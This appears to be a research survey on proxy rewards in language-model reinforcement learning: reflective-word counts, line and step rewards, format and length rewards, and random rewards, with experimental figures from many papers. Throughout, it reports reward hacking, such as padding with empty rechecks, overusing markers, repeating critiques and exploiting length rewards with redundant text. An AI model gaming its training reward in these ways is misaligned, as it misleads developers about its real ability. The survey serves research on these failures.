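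Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, it did so for 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without one, so the word does carry information about errors. But if one step in twenty were wrong and these rates applied to every step, only about 13% of the uses of "wait" would follow an error, and a reward that counts the word would mostly reinforce doubts about correct steps.

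Where the word appears also matters. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a base model with its version after reinforcement learning, which wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens reduced accuracy on 120 AIME problems to 6.25%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Some of these responses may have been long because the model was already struggling, so the insertions may not have caused every failure. Still, using a similar number of reflective words didn't give the base model the trained model's ability.

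*From Outcome to Representation* reports a more favourable result from intervening on the model's internal workings. The intervention raised the average number of reflective words from 113.9 to 156.5, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.67% to 20.00%. The accuracy gain is one more correct answer out of 30 problems, which could easily be chance.

Some developers now use the same kind of word count to penalize responses. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that shrinks in three stages as a correct response uses more words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The penalty applies only to tasks where thinking aloud doesn't belong in the output, and it exempts thinking-mode responses in mathematics and reasoning.

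### Whether added reflection changes answers

A reward can require reflection to be useful as well as to contain certain words. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for writing tasks, which have no single correct answer. It counts a reasoning step as productive if the step contains a phrase such as "wait", "but" or "let me think" and also raises the probability the model assigns to a reference response. With n productive steps, the reward is tanh(n/τ), where τ sets how quickly the reward levels off. If τ is 1, the first productive step earns 0.76, the second adds 0.20 and the third adds only 0.03, so further steps add very little.

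The full method combines this with another reward, which ranks each complete response by how probable it makes the reference. Jiang and colleagues tested both parts on Qwen3-8B, with AI models grading the writing:

| Reward | HelloBench, completion | HelloBench, generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.70 | 41.96 | 71.92 | 76.63 |
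| Reflection only | 33.69 | 46.60 | 68.56 | 77.01 |
| Complete response only | 38.92 | 41.63 | 71.29 | 77.15 |
| Both | 38.91 | 49.79 | 72.89 | 78.19 |

The reflection reward alone left the model worse than before on two of the four tests, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to superficial overthinking. Adding it to the other reward brought an 8-point gain on one test and small gains on two others. This is the best evidence here that a reward tied to reflective words can help, although it required a check on the words' effect and a second reward for the whole response. The check counts improvements but doesn't subtract setbacks, so a model could write a step that makes the reference less probable, then earn credit for a "wait" that reverses the drop.

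*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), on models that answer questions about videos, analyses this problem mathematically. Let a be the share of initial answers that are right, ρ the share of wrong answers that reflection repairs, and δ the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

```
final accuracy = a(1 - δ) + (1 - a)ρ
improvement    = (1 - a)ρ - aδ
```

Suppose reflection corrects 30% of wrong first answers (ρ = 0.3) and spoils 10% of right ones (δ = 0.1). Raising first-answer accuracy a from 0.5 to 0.8 then raises final accuracy from 0.60 to 0.78 but lowers the improvement from reflection from 0.10 to −0.02. A reward for improvement therefore discourages the model from getting the first answer right. Even a reward for a correct final answer gives less credit for a correct first answer when reflection is effective, because reflection can fix some wrong ones.

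*SRPO* (2025) gives a reward of 0.5 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.25 for keeping a right one, 0 for failing to fix a wrong one, and −0.25 for changing a right one to a wrong one. It also rewards a correct first answer, and that reward has to exceed 0.25 for starting right to earn more than making a mistake and fixing it. *M3-AD* (2026), a paper on detecting defects in industrial products, rewards only corrections. It applies a fixed penalty when reflection doesn't change whether the prediction is right, and a larger one when reflection makes a correct prediction wrong. The fixed penalty discourages empty reflection, but it also penalizes a sensible check whenever the original answer turns out to be right.

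Training on examples of successful correction may not teach a model to correct itself. *First Try Matters* (2025) fine-tuned two models on reasoning data that varied in the proportion of reflections that corrected a wrong answer. A higher proportion did not make the models better at fixing their own wrong answers, and accuracy and response length stayed similar. In a related experiment, more reflection in the training data mainly improved the first answer. Both experiments used imitation rather than a reward, but they show that training on reflective text can raise accuracy without making the reflection itself correct more mistakes.

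On writing tasks, *R2-Write* (2026) evaluated whether each reflection identified a real problem, whether the proposed revision suited the task, and whether the final text included it. Rewarding the quality of reflection and revision substantially improved these scores and produced reasoning 20% shorter than standard reinforcement learning did. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) also rewards reflections that correctly judge the previous step and propose a valid correction, and it penalises bare complaints such as "This is wrong".

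Such rewards depend on a judge that can recognise a real revision. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. Their weighted labels put the share of revisions at 1.3% before training and 15.9% after. One AI judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another's roughly matched the experts'. A developer who relied on the first judge would have concluded that training made revision less common.

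### Warning signs during training

These runs suggest several measurements to watch alongside the reward:

- **Truncation rate.** When 52.9% of responses reach the limit, accuracy can't exceed 47.1% unless some of them give an answer before the cut. Measuring accuracy among completed responses helps to distinguish lost answers from worse reasoning, although the completed responses may come from easier problems.
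- **Repetition.** Xin and colleagues measured the longest passage that occurs more than once, as a share of the response. The share was high at the start even in a run that rewarded only correct answers, because the untrained model stacked up empty answer boxes, and it fell within 15 steps. A later rise is therefore more informative than a high value at the start.
- **Length rising while accuracy stays flat.** Chen and colleagues saw this in some of their settings and concluded that the extra tokens were no longer useful.
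- **The proxy rising while the outcome reward falls.** In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a model learned to write critiques, with a process reward for matching human ones. Late in training, responses became excessively long and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The model was repeating identical critiques.

Reading a few responses can reveal padding that these measurements miss. In an example from Xin and colleagues' work on length rewards, a model has to find a nonzero number x in a problem about two dog walkers. It sets up the wrong equation and gets x = 0. It then writes that it should recheck the problem and will solve it "step by step again", but repeats the same equation. A reward based on counting reflective words would favor this recheck, although it changes nothing.

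None of these signs is enough on its own to identify the cause. For example, Yeo and colleagues' first models also reached the token limit, even though their reward ignored length.

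## Training runs that reward step counts and calculation symbols

A small model trained with a reward for writing three lines of reasoning scored 64.9% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 43.8% without it. An audit of its responses found no sign of simple padding, but some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Other rewards in the same experiments left the model able to solve almost no problems.

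### A search over 50 reward functions

Ahmadi and colleagues kept the model, the data and the training settings fixed and varied only the reward. In each of five rounds, Kimi K2 received 20 sample problems with their answers and wrote ten candidate reward functions. The researchers combined each candidate with three fixed rewards, two for format and one for the answer, and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the combined reward in a separate run of 500 GRPO steps. The problems came from GSM8K, which has 7,473 grade-school word problems for training and 1,319 for testing. After each round, Kimi K2 received a ranking of the candidates so far, with instructions to try something different. The search took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card.

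The ranking used F1, a score that usually balances two kinds of error. In this case it reduces to accuracy. A right answer counts as a true positive, a wrong answer as a false positive, and a response with no readable answer as a false negative. These three counts add up to the number of questions, so if a is the accuracy:

```
F1 = 2a/(1 + a)
```

An F1 of 0.609 and an accuracy of 43.8% are therefore the same result. These are the five best candidates, with accuracies below the second row calculated from the formula:

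| Added reward | What it scores | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed rewards only) | | 0.609 | 43.8% |
| thinking_steps_count | Lines of reasoning, up to three | 0.787 | 64.9% |
| thinking_has_calc | At least one calculation | 0.786 | 64.7% |
| numeric_reasoning_depth | Density of numbers | 0.783 | 64.3% |
| step_by_step_accuracy | Calculations and the answer | 0.779 | 63.8% |
| reasoning_completeness | Reasoning and the answer | 0.754 | 60.5% |

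The three best candidates ignore whether the answer is right. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that these candidates help because a fixed reward already scores the answer, so scoring it again adds little. Among the ten best candidates, the four that scored only the reasoning had an average F1 of 0.759, against 0.695 for the two that scored only the answer. They call this only suggestive because the groups are so small.

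Most candidates made little difference, with F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.65, some above and some below the score without any added reward. Only about six of the 50 exceeded 60% accuracy.

### What the combined reward favours

One fixed reward gives 3 points if the response has correctly paired tags around both its reasoning and its answer. Another gives 0.5 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once and deducts 1 for each that doesn't. With the answer score and the line count added, four possible responses score as follows:

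| Response | Paired tags | Single tags | Answer | Line count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all tags, one line | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9.0 |
| Wrong, all tags, three lines | 3 | 2 | −1.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Wrong, all tags, one line | 3 | 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Right, solution tags but no reasoning block | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1.0 |

The wrong answer with three lines scores 5.5 points more than the right answer with no reasoning block. Without the line count, the wrong answer would still score higher, by 3.5 to 2.

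If these four responses formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be 1.28, 0.43, −0.26 and −1.45, in table order. Without the line count, they would be 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. Adding the line count makes training reinforce the wrong three-line response instead of discouraging it. It also more strongly discourages leaving out the reasoning block, so a reward that appears to be about steps also teaches the model to use the required format.

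### The audit for padding

Any three lines of text earn the full line-count reward. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore examined how the policy trained with this reward answered the 1,319 test problems:

| | All responses | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of lines | 6.13 | 6.47 | 5.51 |
| Share of lines with a calculation | not given | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Responses had a median of 6 lines, with a 10th percentile of 3 and a 90th percentile of 10. The policy usually wrote well over the three lines it needed, which the paper takes as a sign that the lines arose naturally. The paper also argues that padding would make right and wrong responses similar in length, or make the wrong ones longer, but right responses had more lines and a larger share of calculations. It concludes that the evidence does not support the simplest line-padding hypothesis, though the audit can't rule out subtler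 hacks.

The audit lacks a comparison with the policy trained on the fixed rewards alone. If that policy also wrote about six lines, the line-count reward had little effect on length, and the accuracy gain must have come from something else, such as more consistent use of tags. If it wrote only one or two, the reward did add lines, but it would still be unclear whether they helped.

Comparing right and wrong responses also can't detect padding that occurs equally in both. If every response opened with two useless lines restating the question, the rest would average 4.47 lines in right responses and 3.51 in wrong ones, and the gap would still be 0.96 lines. Multiplying the published averages gives roughly 4.1 calculation lines in a right response and 2.8 in a wrong one, leaving 2.4 and 2.7 lines of other text. The audit doesn't show whether this other text is useful explanation or padding.

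Problem difficulty tends to make wrong responses longer, so the gap on any single problem could be larger than 0.96 lines. Difficulty could bias the calculation shares in the opposite direction. The pattern misses expressions such as "20% of 50" and "3 * $5", so if problems with percentages or prices are harder, wrong responses will seem to contain fewer calculations than they do. The audit has only one response per problem, so it can't compare right and wrong responses to the same problem.

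The reward for line count also stops rising at three lines, which about nine in ten responses reached. Padding beyond that point would have added no reward, so the average of six lines is weak evidence of what the model would do if every extra line were rewarded. The result is better evidence that a low cap limits the damage from a crude count, as the cap on reflective words probably did in Chen, Min and colleagues' experiment.

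Longer training might have produced a different result. A run of 500 steps with an effective batch size of 4 covers at most 2,000 problems, and Yeo and colleagues' model began to repeat itself only after enough training. Performance may also still have been changing when the runs stopped. A pilot with five added rewards reached 59.1% after 300 steps, while similar combinations reached 64 to 66% after 500.

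Finally, Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates on the same test problems they used to report results, which favours lucky runs. They trained their best combination of rewards with three random seeds and reached accuracies of 66.0%, 65.2% and 62.7%. With that much variation, plus the sampling error of a test this size, the best of 50 equally good rewards would beat their average by about 5 points by luck. The line count's 21-point lead is too large for luck to explain fully, although the fixed rewards were tested in only one run.

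### How much of the gain is formatting

All the accuracies so far use strict parsing, which counts an answer only if it appears inside the solution tags. Ahmadi and colleagues also tried flexible parsing, which looks for a number elsewhere in the response when the tags don't yield one:

| Added rewards | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed rewards only) | 43.8% | not reported |
| Line count | 64.9% | 66.9% |
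| Three best | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Five best | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| One from each round | 66.0% | 67.3% |

The three best rewards combined scored lower than any of them alone under strict parsing. Under flexible parsing, the combination had the highest score in the table, although the differences were too small to matter. Its low score under strict parsing was therefore a formatting problem. The published recall implies that about 18.6% of its responses had no readable answer in the tags, and flexible parsing found a correct answer in roughly half of those.

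Ahmadi and colleagues don't report a flexible score for the fixed rewards alone, so it's unclear how much of the line count's gain comes from formatting. If flexible parsing added 9.2 points, as it did for the three best rewards, the fixed rewards would score 53.0%, and the line count's gain would shrink from 21 points to 14. Flexible parsing would have to add 23 points to eliminate the gain.

They conclude that strict tagging accounts for only 1 to 2 points of the larger combinations' accuracy. That figure measures how much those policies still lose through bad formatting, not how much they gained over the fixed rewards by learning the format. Their comparison with off-the-shelf models also leaves out Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so it doesn't show how many of these problems the model could solve before training.

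### Three rewards that made the model collapse

Three candidates did far worse than the fixed rewards alone: a bonus for brevity (F1 0.059), a ban on writing the answer in the reasoning (0.105) and a length band (0.172).

The brevity bonus gives up to 5 points for a right answer with little reasoning. The model trained with it learned to write an almost empty reasoning block followed by an arbitrary number. It gave a readable answer 99.3% of the time, but 1,270 of the 1,319 answers were wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues think the bonus dominated training before the model had learned to solve the problems, and that right answers then became too rare to reverse this. GRPO makes recovery hard because a group of four short, well-formatted and clearly wrong responses has no effect on the policy.

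The ban on stating the right answer in the reasoning gives a response −1 if the answer appears there and +1 if it doesn't. The model learned to leave the answer out of its reasoning and then guess, and its accuracy fell to 5.5%. Even when every response in a group is wrong, the ban penalises those whose reasoning contains the right answer.

The length band gives 3 points for 100 to 400 characters of reasoning and −1 otherwise. Under this reward, the model ended up writing short, incomplete working, and its accuracy was 9.4%. The 400-character limit explains failures on hard problems, but the full solution to the pencil problem takes only 133 characters, so the limit alone doesn't explain why the model failed on about nine problems in ten.

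The brevity bonus went only to correct answers, so the lack of a correctness gate, which Ahmadi and colleagues blame, can't explain all three collapses. They also recommend always keeping the fixed rewards on, but doing so in all three runs did not prevent the collapses.

Comparing the rewards that different policies would earn suggests that the three cases are not alike. The table adds the answer score to the candidate reward, assumes equal formatting and ignores partial credit for near misses:

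| Added reward | Accuracy after collapse | Average score after collapse | Average score at 43.8% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity bonus | 3.0% | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| Ban on writing the answer | 5.5% | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Length band | 9.4% | 1.9 | −0.5 |

The last column assumes the worst case for ordinary reasoning, in which it never earns a brevity bonus, mentions the answer whenever it is right, and always falls outside the length band. Even so, ordinary reasoning would have earned more than the collapsed policies did under the first two rewards. Training seems to have got stuck in those runs, and the models didn't succeed in gaming the reward. The length band could have rewarded the model for becoming less accurate, but only if more than about 39% of its normal responses fell outside the band. If all of them fell inside, the last figure would be 3.5 instead of −0.5.

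One bad reward can also ruin a combination. As a control, Ahmadi and colleagues drew five candidates at random, and the draw included the brevity bonus. Accuracy fell to 2.4%, despite the three fixed rewards and the four other candidates. They take this as proof that ranked selection, rather than having more rewards, produces the gain. But this was a single draw, and a typical random set might have done much better, since a random set of five would avoid all three harmful rewards 72% of the time.

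### Step and marker rewards in other experiments

Rewarding step markers may help small models more than larger ones. Nagar and colleagues found the reward min(1, k/3), where k is the number of step markers, useful for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but not for one with 8 billion. They used it with a repetition penalty to stabilise the small model's early training. The difference could arise because a model that already writes three markers in nearly every response gets no training signal from this reward. They don't report accuracy with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

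Chawla and colleagues used their graded step score in every run on GSM8K, so their results can't isolate its effect either. The combined reward made little difference to accuracy. With standard GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model finished at 84.6%, the same accuracy measured before training. They report a gain because they lower the starting figure by 1.5 points to allow for sensitivity to the prompt format.

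The model with the highest combined reward isn't necessarily the most accurate. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models on GSM8K with rewards for correct answers, tags and the presence of a number. A 7-billion-parameter model earned the highest reward, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model was the most accurate. On multiple-choice science questions, the three models ranked in the same order by reward and by accuracy.

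Rewarding every step that passes a simple check can help at first and do harm later. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. Its reward rule gave 1 point for each action unless the action was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier action with the same result. After ten iterations, GRPO with this rule beat GRPO alone. By iteration 60, the agent trained with the rule succeeded in 11.7% of validation tasks, compared with 32.0% for GRPO alone. Idle actions, such as looking around and checking its inventory, had also become more common.

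When a learned model scored the actions instead, success rose to 71.1% and idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%. Step-level credit could therefore work on these tasks, so the fault lay with the simple rule. These figures come from single runs, and actions differ from reasoning text, but a test that stopped after ten iterations would have favoured the rule. A line count tested for only 500 steps could likewise look better than it would in a longer run.

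Rewarding markers can also backfire when they are meant to shorten reasoning. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, taught a model to write a skip marker in place of a redundant step, then rewarded the proportion of markers among its steps. The model can raise this proportion by adding markers without removing any steps. If 4 of 10 steps are markers, adding 8 more raises the proportion from 40% to 67% (12 of 18). In their tests, this reward led the model to overuse the marker and write longer text, and accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 88.17% to 51.00%. A penalty for too many markers restored most of the accuracy.

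Checking that each step is true doesn't prevent padding. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a trained checker rewarded every sentence that was faithful to the source text, and the model learned to write correct sentences that added no information. The paper proposes comparing each sentence with the most similar earlier one and penalising it for repetition. Comparing it with every similar earlier sentence would penalise long reasoning too heavily, because useful steps on the same subject often resemble one another.

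Training can also push the number of steps down. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes an experiment with a process reward model in which the training rule subtracted, at each step, the average process reward of the other responses. If that average were 0.2, a response with two steps would lose 0.4 in total and one with ten steps would lose 2.0. The model eventually wrote everything as one step. The step count depends on where the model puts the breaks, which it can move without changing its reasoning.

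Rewards that examine the content of steps have had modest success. *R1-VL* (2025) rewarded accurate and valid reasoning steps in a model that solves mathematical problems about images. The model scored 63.5% on the MathVista benchmark, compared with 62.3% when trained with an outcome reward and 61.7% before reinforcement learning.

### Process rewards that had no effect

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report in an appendix to *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* that they tried a wide range of process rewards and found none that worked. Their models had to derive a conclusion from a set of statements or recognise that it didn't follow. One dataset used equations about the prices of restaurant dishes, and the other used chains of logical implications. About half the questions in each had no valid derivation.

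They divided the reasoning into steps at sentence endings, line breaks or explicit step tags. To score the steps, they tried matching intermediate values against the correct ones, asking an AI judge, and using the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty. They also tried rewarding the reasoning separately from the answer and combining the two rewards with different weights. None of these methods gave a useful training signal for any of the three Qwen models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) on either dataset.

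With GRPO and no process reward, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every price question, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. Adding a correct derivation to each group as an extra response, so that the answer scores no longer tied, raised accuracy to 65.7%, 60.6% and 99.3% for the three models. The models could therefore learn at least part of the task from a better signal, but the process rewards didn't provide one. Even the plausible process rewards were specific to a single task, since a rule that matches prices can't check logical implications.

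Without accuracy figures, this null result doesn't show how close any of the rewards came to working. Still, matching intermediate values failed here while counting lines did well on GSM8K, even though matching values uses far more information. The models' very different starting levels may explain this. Llama reached 43.8% on GSM8K with the fixed rewards alone, whereas the Qwen models, before training, solved at most 0.7% of the price questions that had an answer. A reward for the form of reasoning may work only when the model can already solve many of the problems.

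## What rewards for correct format achieve

The strongest evidence for crude proxies comes from a mathematics model that improved without anyone checking its answers during training. Rewarding well-formed answers of moderate length raised its average score on three benchmarks from 36.6% to 56.8%, while training with an answer key raised it to 53.0%. However, the same model also improves a great deal when the rewards are random, which weakens the evidence for the proxy.

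### What a format reward checks

A model receives a format reward for putting the parts of its response where a program can find them. DeepSeek-R1 had to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so a single irrelevant word between the reasoning tags would pass.

Xin and colleagues require less structure, and a response can pass without any reasoning, but its final answer must be valid mathematics inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a box around it. `\boxed{\frac{3}{2}}` passes, while an empty box and `\boxed{x +* 2}` fail.

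Unlike a linear length bonus, a format reward has a natural limit, because a response either has the right format or doesn't. It also makes answers readable to the grading program.

### Training without an answer key

Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems, in separate runs for each reward. One run rewarded correct answers, one rewarded format alone, and one combined format with a length curve that peaks at half the maximum length. Converting their percentages gives these numbers of problems solved:

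| Reward | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH-500 (500) | AMC 2023 (83) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 254 | 35 | 36.6% |
| Format only | 8 | 363 | 46 | 51.6% |
| Correct answer | 8 | 373 | 48 | 53.0% |
| Format and length | 10 | 384 | 50 | 56.8% |

Rewarding correct format alone worked as well as rewarding correct answers for about the first 15 training steps, when roughly 85% of the total improvement occurred. After that, the format reward produced hardly any further improvement by step 100.

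GRPO compares responses within a group, which can explain the stall. In a related experiment, the share of responses with valid format rose from 87.3% before training to 96.3% after format-only training. If responses pass or fail independently, the chance that all eight in a group pass and therefore tie rises from 34% to 74%. Failures probably cluster on certain problems, which would make ties even more common.

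Responses rarely have the same length, so the length curve still provides a signal when every response is well formatted. Responses became shorter over the first 30 steps under all three rewards. With the length curve, they then grew by 14%, while average accuracy improved by 10.5%. Xin and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra length was useful reasoning. Average scores varied little, between 55.4% and 57.4%, when the curve peaked at 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the maximum length. With a peak at 10%, responses kept shrinking and accuracy fell after an initial jump.

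The format-and-length reward's lead over answer checking is much less certain than its improvement over the untrained model. With that reward, the model solved 444 of the 613 problems, against 429 with answer checking. The average gives AIME's 30 problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH-500, so two extra AIME problems account for more than half the lead. In a second pair of runs, on a different training set, the format-and-length reward led by 55.7% to 52.1%. With it, the model solved four more AIME problems, the same number on MATH-500 and two fewer on AMC. The two rewards were probably about equally good for this model.

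### Results for other models

Answer checking did better on the largest Qwen model and on the Llama and Mistral models. These are averages over the same three benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Format only | Format and length | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
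| Mistral-7B (Mathstral) | 23.6% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.7% | 13.1% |

Xin and colleagues note that their method reaches more than 90% of the score from answer checking on every model. This comparison overstates how much the method helps, because the 72-billion-parameter model already reaches 87% of that score without training. The format-and-length reward produced 78% of the improvement from answer checking for the 72B model, 85% for Llama and 88% for Mistral. Format alone produced only 44% for Mistral.

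All five models had extra training in mathematics before these experiments. The "Llama" model is OctoThinker, a version of Llama 3.1 trained further to prepare it for reinforcement learning, so its result may not apply to the ordinary Llama. Xin and colleagues expect limited gains if the starting model is weak at the task.

DeepSeek-Math's low starting score on MATH-500 probably reflects unreadable answers more than an inability to do mathematics. The model scored 1.0% before training and 27.4% after training that rewarded format regardless of whether the answer was right.

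### Abilities the model already had

Xin and colleagues argue that their results arise because reinforcement learning mainly brings out knowledge from pretraining. Their main evidence is pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled responses is correct. On MATH-500, it was 94.0% before training and between 94.0% and 94.4% after each of the three kinds of training. Before this training, the model could therefore find nearly all the answers, but not reliably on the first try.

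The measure had little room to rise on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, it rose from 63.3% to 66.7% with either format reward, a gain of one problem, and to 73.3% with answer checking, a gain of three. These differences are too small to show whether answer checking taught the model something new.

Another of their experiments helps to separate readable answers from better ones. They sampled responses to MATH-500 at random instead of always taking the most probable token. If every right answer was also in valid format, the last column follows by division:

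| Training | Valid format | Right | Right among valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 71% |
| Format only | 96.3% | 70.1% | 73% |
| Correct answer | 95.0% | 74.0% | 78% |

If format training had only made more answers readable, and the share of those that were correct had stayed at 71%, accuracy would have risen by 6.4 points, about three-quarters of the actual 8.4-point gain. Answer checking improved the answers themselves more than format training did. The comparison is rough because the responses that became readable may have been on harder problems than the rest.

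The table also shows how much the baseline depends on the way a model chooses tokens. The untrained model solved 50.8% of MATH-500 when it always took the most probable token, 11 points less than when it sampled. When measured without sampling, format training appears to add about 22 points instead of 8.

Imitation gave similar results, reaching 71.3%, when the model learned from its own well-formatted responses. The score was only 51.3% when it learned from worked solutions supplied with the correct answers. This fits the view that the useful solutions were already among the model's own outputs.

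### Random and wrong rewards

If training mostly draws out existing abilities, the reward may hardly need to relate to mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards. Their format reward accepted any response with a non-empty box. The random reward was 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the response. For the wrong-answer reward, they used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave that answer.

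The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Combining the figures they give for two points in training shows how each run developed:

| Reward | Step 150 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Model's most common answer | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Wrong answer | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% |

The format reward looked like a successful proxy at step 150. By step 300, the model trained on it had lost about 8 points, the only large fall in the table, and scored lower than the model rewarded by coin toss.

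Rewarding wrong answers may work because many wrong labels are close to the truth, so much of the reasoning that leads to them is sound. It may also work because a response has to state an answer clearly to match any label. Neither explanation applies to random rewards, which are as likely to reinforce a bad response as a good one.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping makes training with random rewards reinforce what the model already tends to write. GRPO stops raising a token's probability in an update once it exceeds a limit, typically 1.2 times the old probability. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Without clipping, random rewards produced no consistent improvement over 650 steps, and accuracy rose or fell by chance.

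In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on this effect and conclude that it is too weak to teach the model anything by itself. They argue instead that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model, because it writes fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by luck. The dispute matters less for format rewards, because they do favour some responses over others. As expected, Xin and colleagues still reached an average of 55.0% with clipping turned off.

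### The word "python" as a reward

Training strengthens Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, even though the model has no way to run it. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the responses without code. Under most of the rewards, the share with code rose to around 90% within 15 training steps, and under the random reward it eventually reached 95.6%.

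Shao and colleagues then used a crude keyword proxy, rewarding any response that contained the string "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of the model's responses contained code, and accuracy improved at least as much as when they made the model open with "Let's solve this using Python", which alone had raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

The word "python" does not help other models in this way. The same opening sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The fine-tuned OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its responses but did better without it. A plain format reward made this model worse, while a format reward that excluded responses containing "python" improved it by 8.9 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same exclusion removed the benefit of the format reward. The format reward seems to have helped Qwen partly by encouraging responses that contain "python",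 which it did not explicitly reward.

### Memorised problems

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none of the endings exactly.

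When Qwen was trained on newly generated arithmetic that it could not have memorised, rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable benefit, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly ruined performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the memorisation hypothesis to format-only rewards, proposing that they too can switch a model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

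Memorisation probably can't explain all of the format reward's effect. Xin and colleagues also tested their models on AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and MinervaMath, where Qwen shows little sign of having memorised the problems. The average score rose from 5.2% to 14.6% when they rewarded format alone, 16.3% when they rewarded correct answers, and 18.8% when they rewarded format and length. On LiveMathBench, though, rewarding correct answers worked best.

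However, the prompt still affects scores on unfamiliar problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much lower when questions use the standard chat template, which the models had not learned to use. On MATH-500, much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it could reach without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training.

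### Random rewards beyond Qwen

In the first experiments with random rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, which suggested that Qwen was a special case. But Chen, Li and colleagues later reported gains for Llama and QwQ models. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied OLMo-2 checkpoints from different points in its original training and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems.

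At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Rewards for correct answers added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. After a little more training on selected, task-focused data, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. The eight runs varied widely. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the others gained far less or nothing. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three.

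These problems were new, so memorised answers can't explain the successes. Another test suggests that the prompt mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to show the reasoning and give the answer on a line with a particular format. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never went above 23%. The model may have learned to follow the instruction more reliably, and Mao and colleagues accept that it may only have become better at producing answers it could already find.

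*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic answer checking, describes the cause as unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations can also be true together, since a model could have memorised some problems, improved its formatting and switched to a more accurate style of solution in the same run.

### Signs of gaming in the format-and-length runs

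Exact repetition stayed low after the first steps of training, but Xin and colleagues describe "over-reflection", in which the model keeps switching approaches on a hard problem and often fails to solve it. Some of these responses repeat phrases, and Xin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be exploiting the length reward by adding redundant text.

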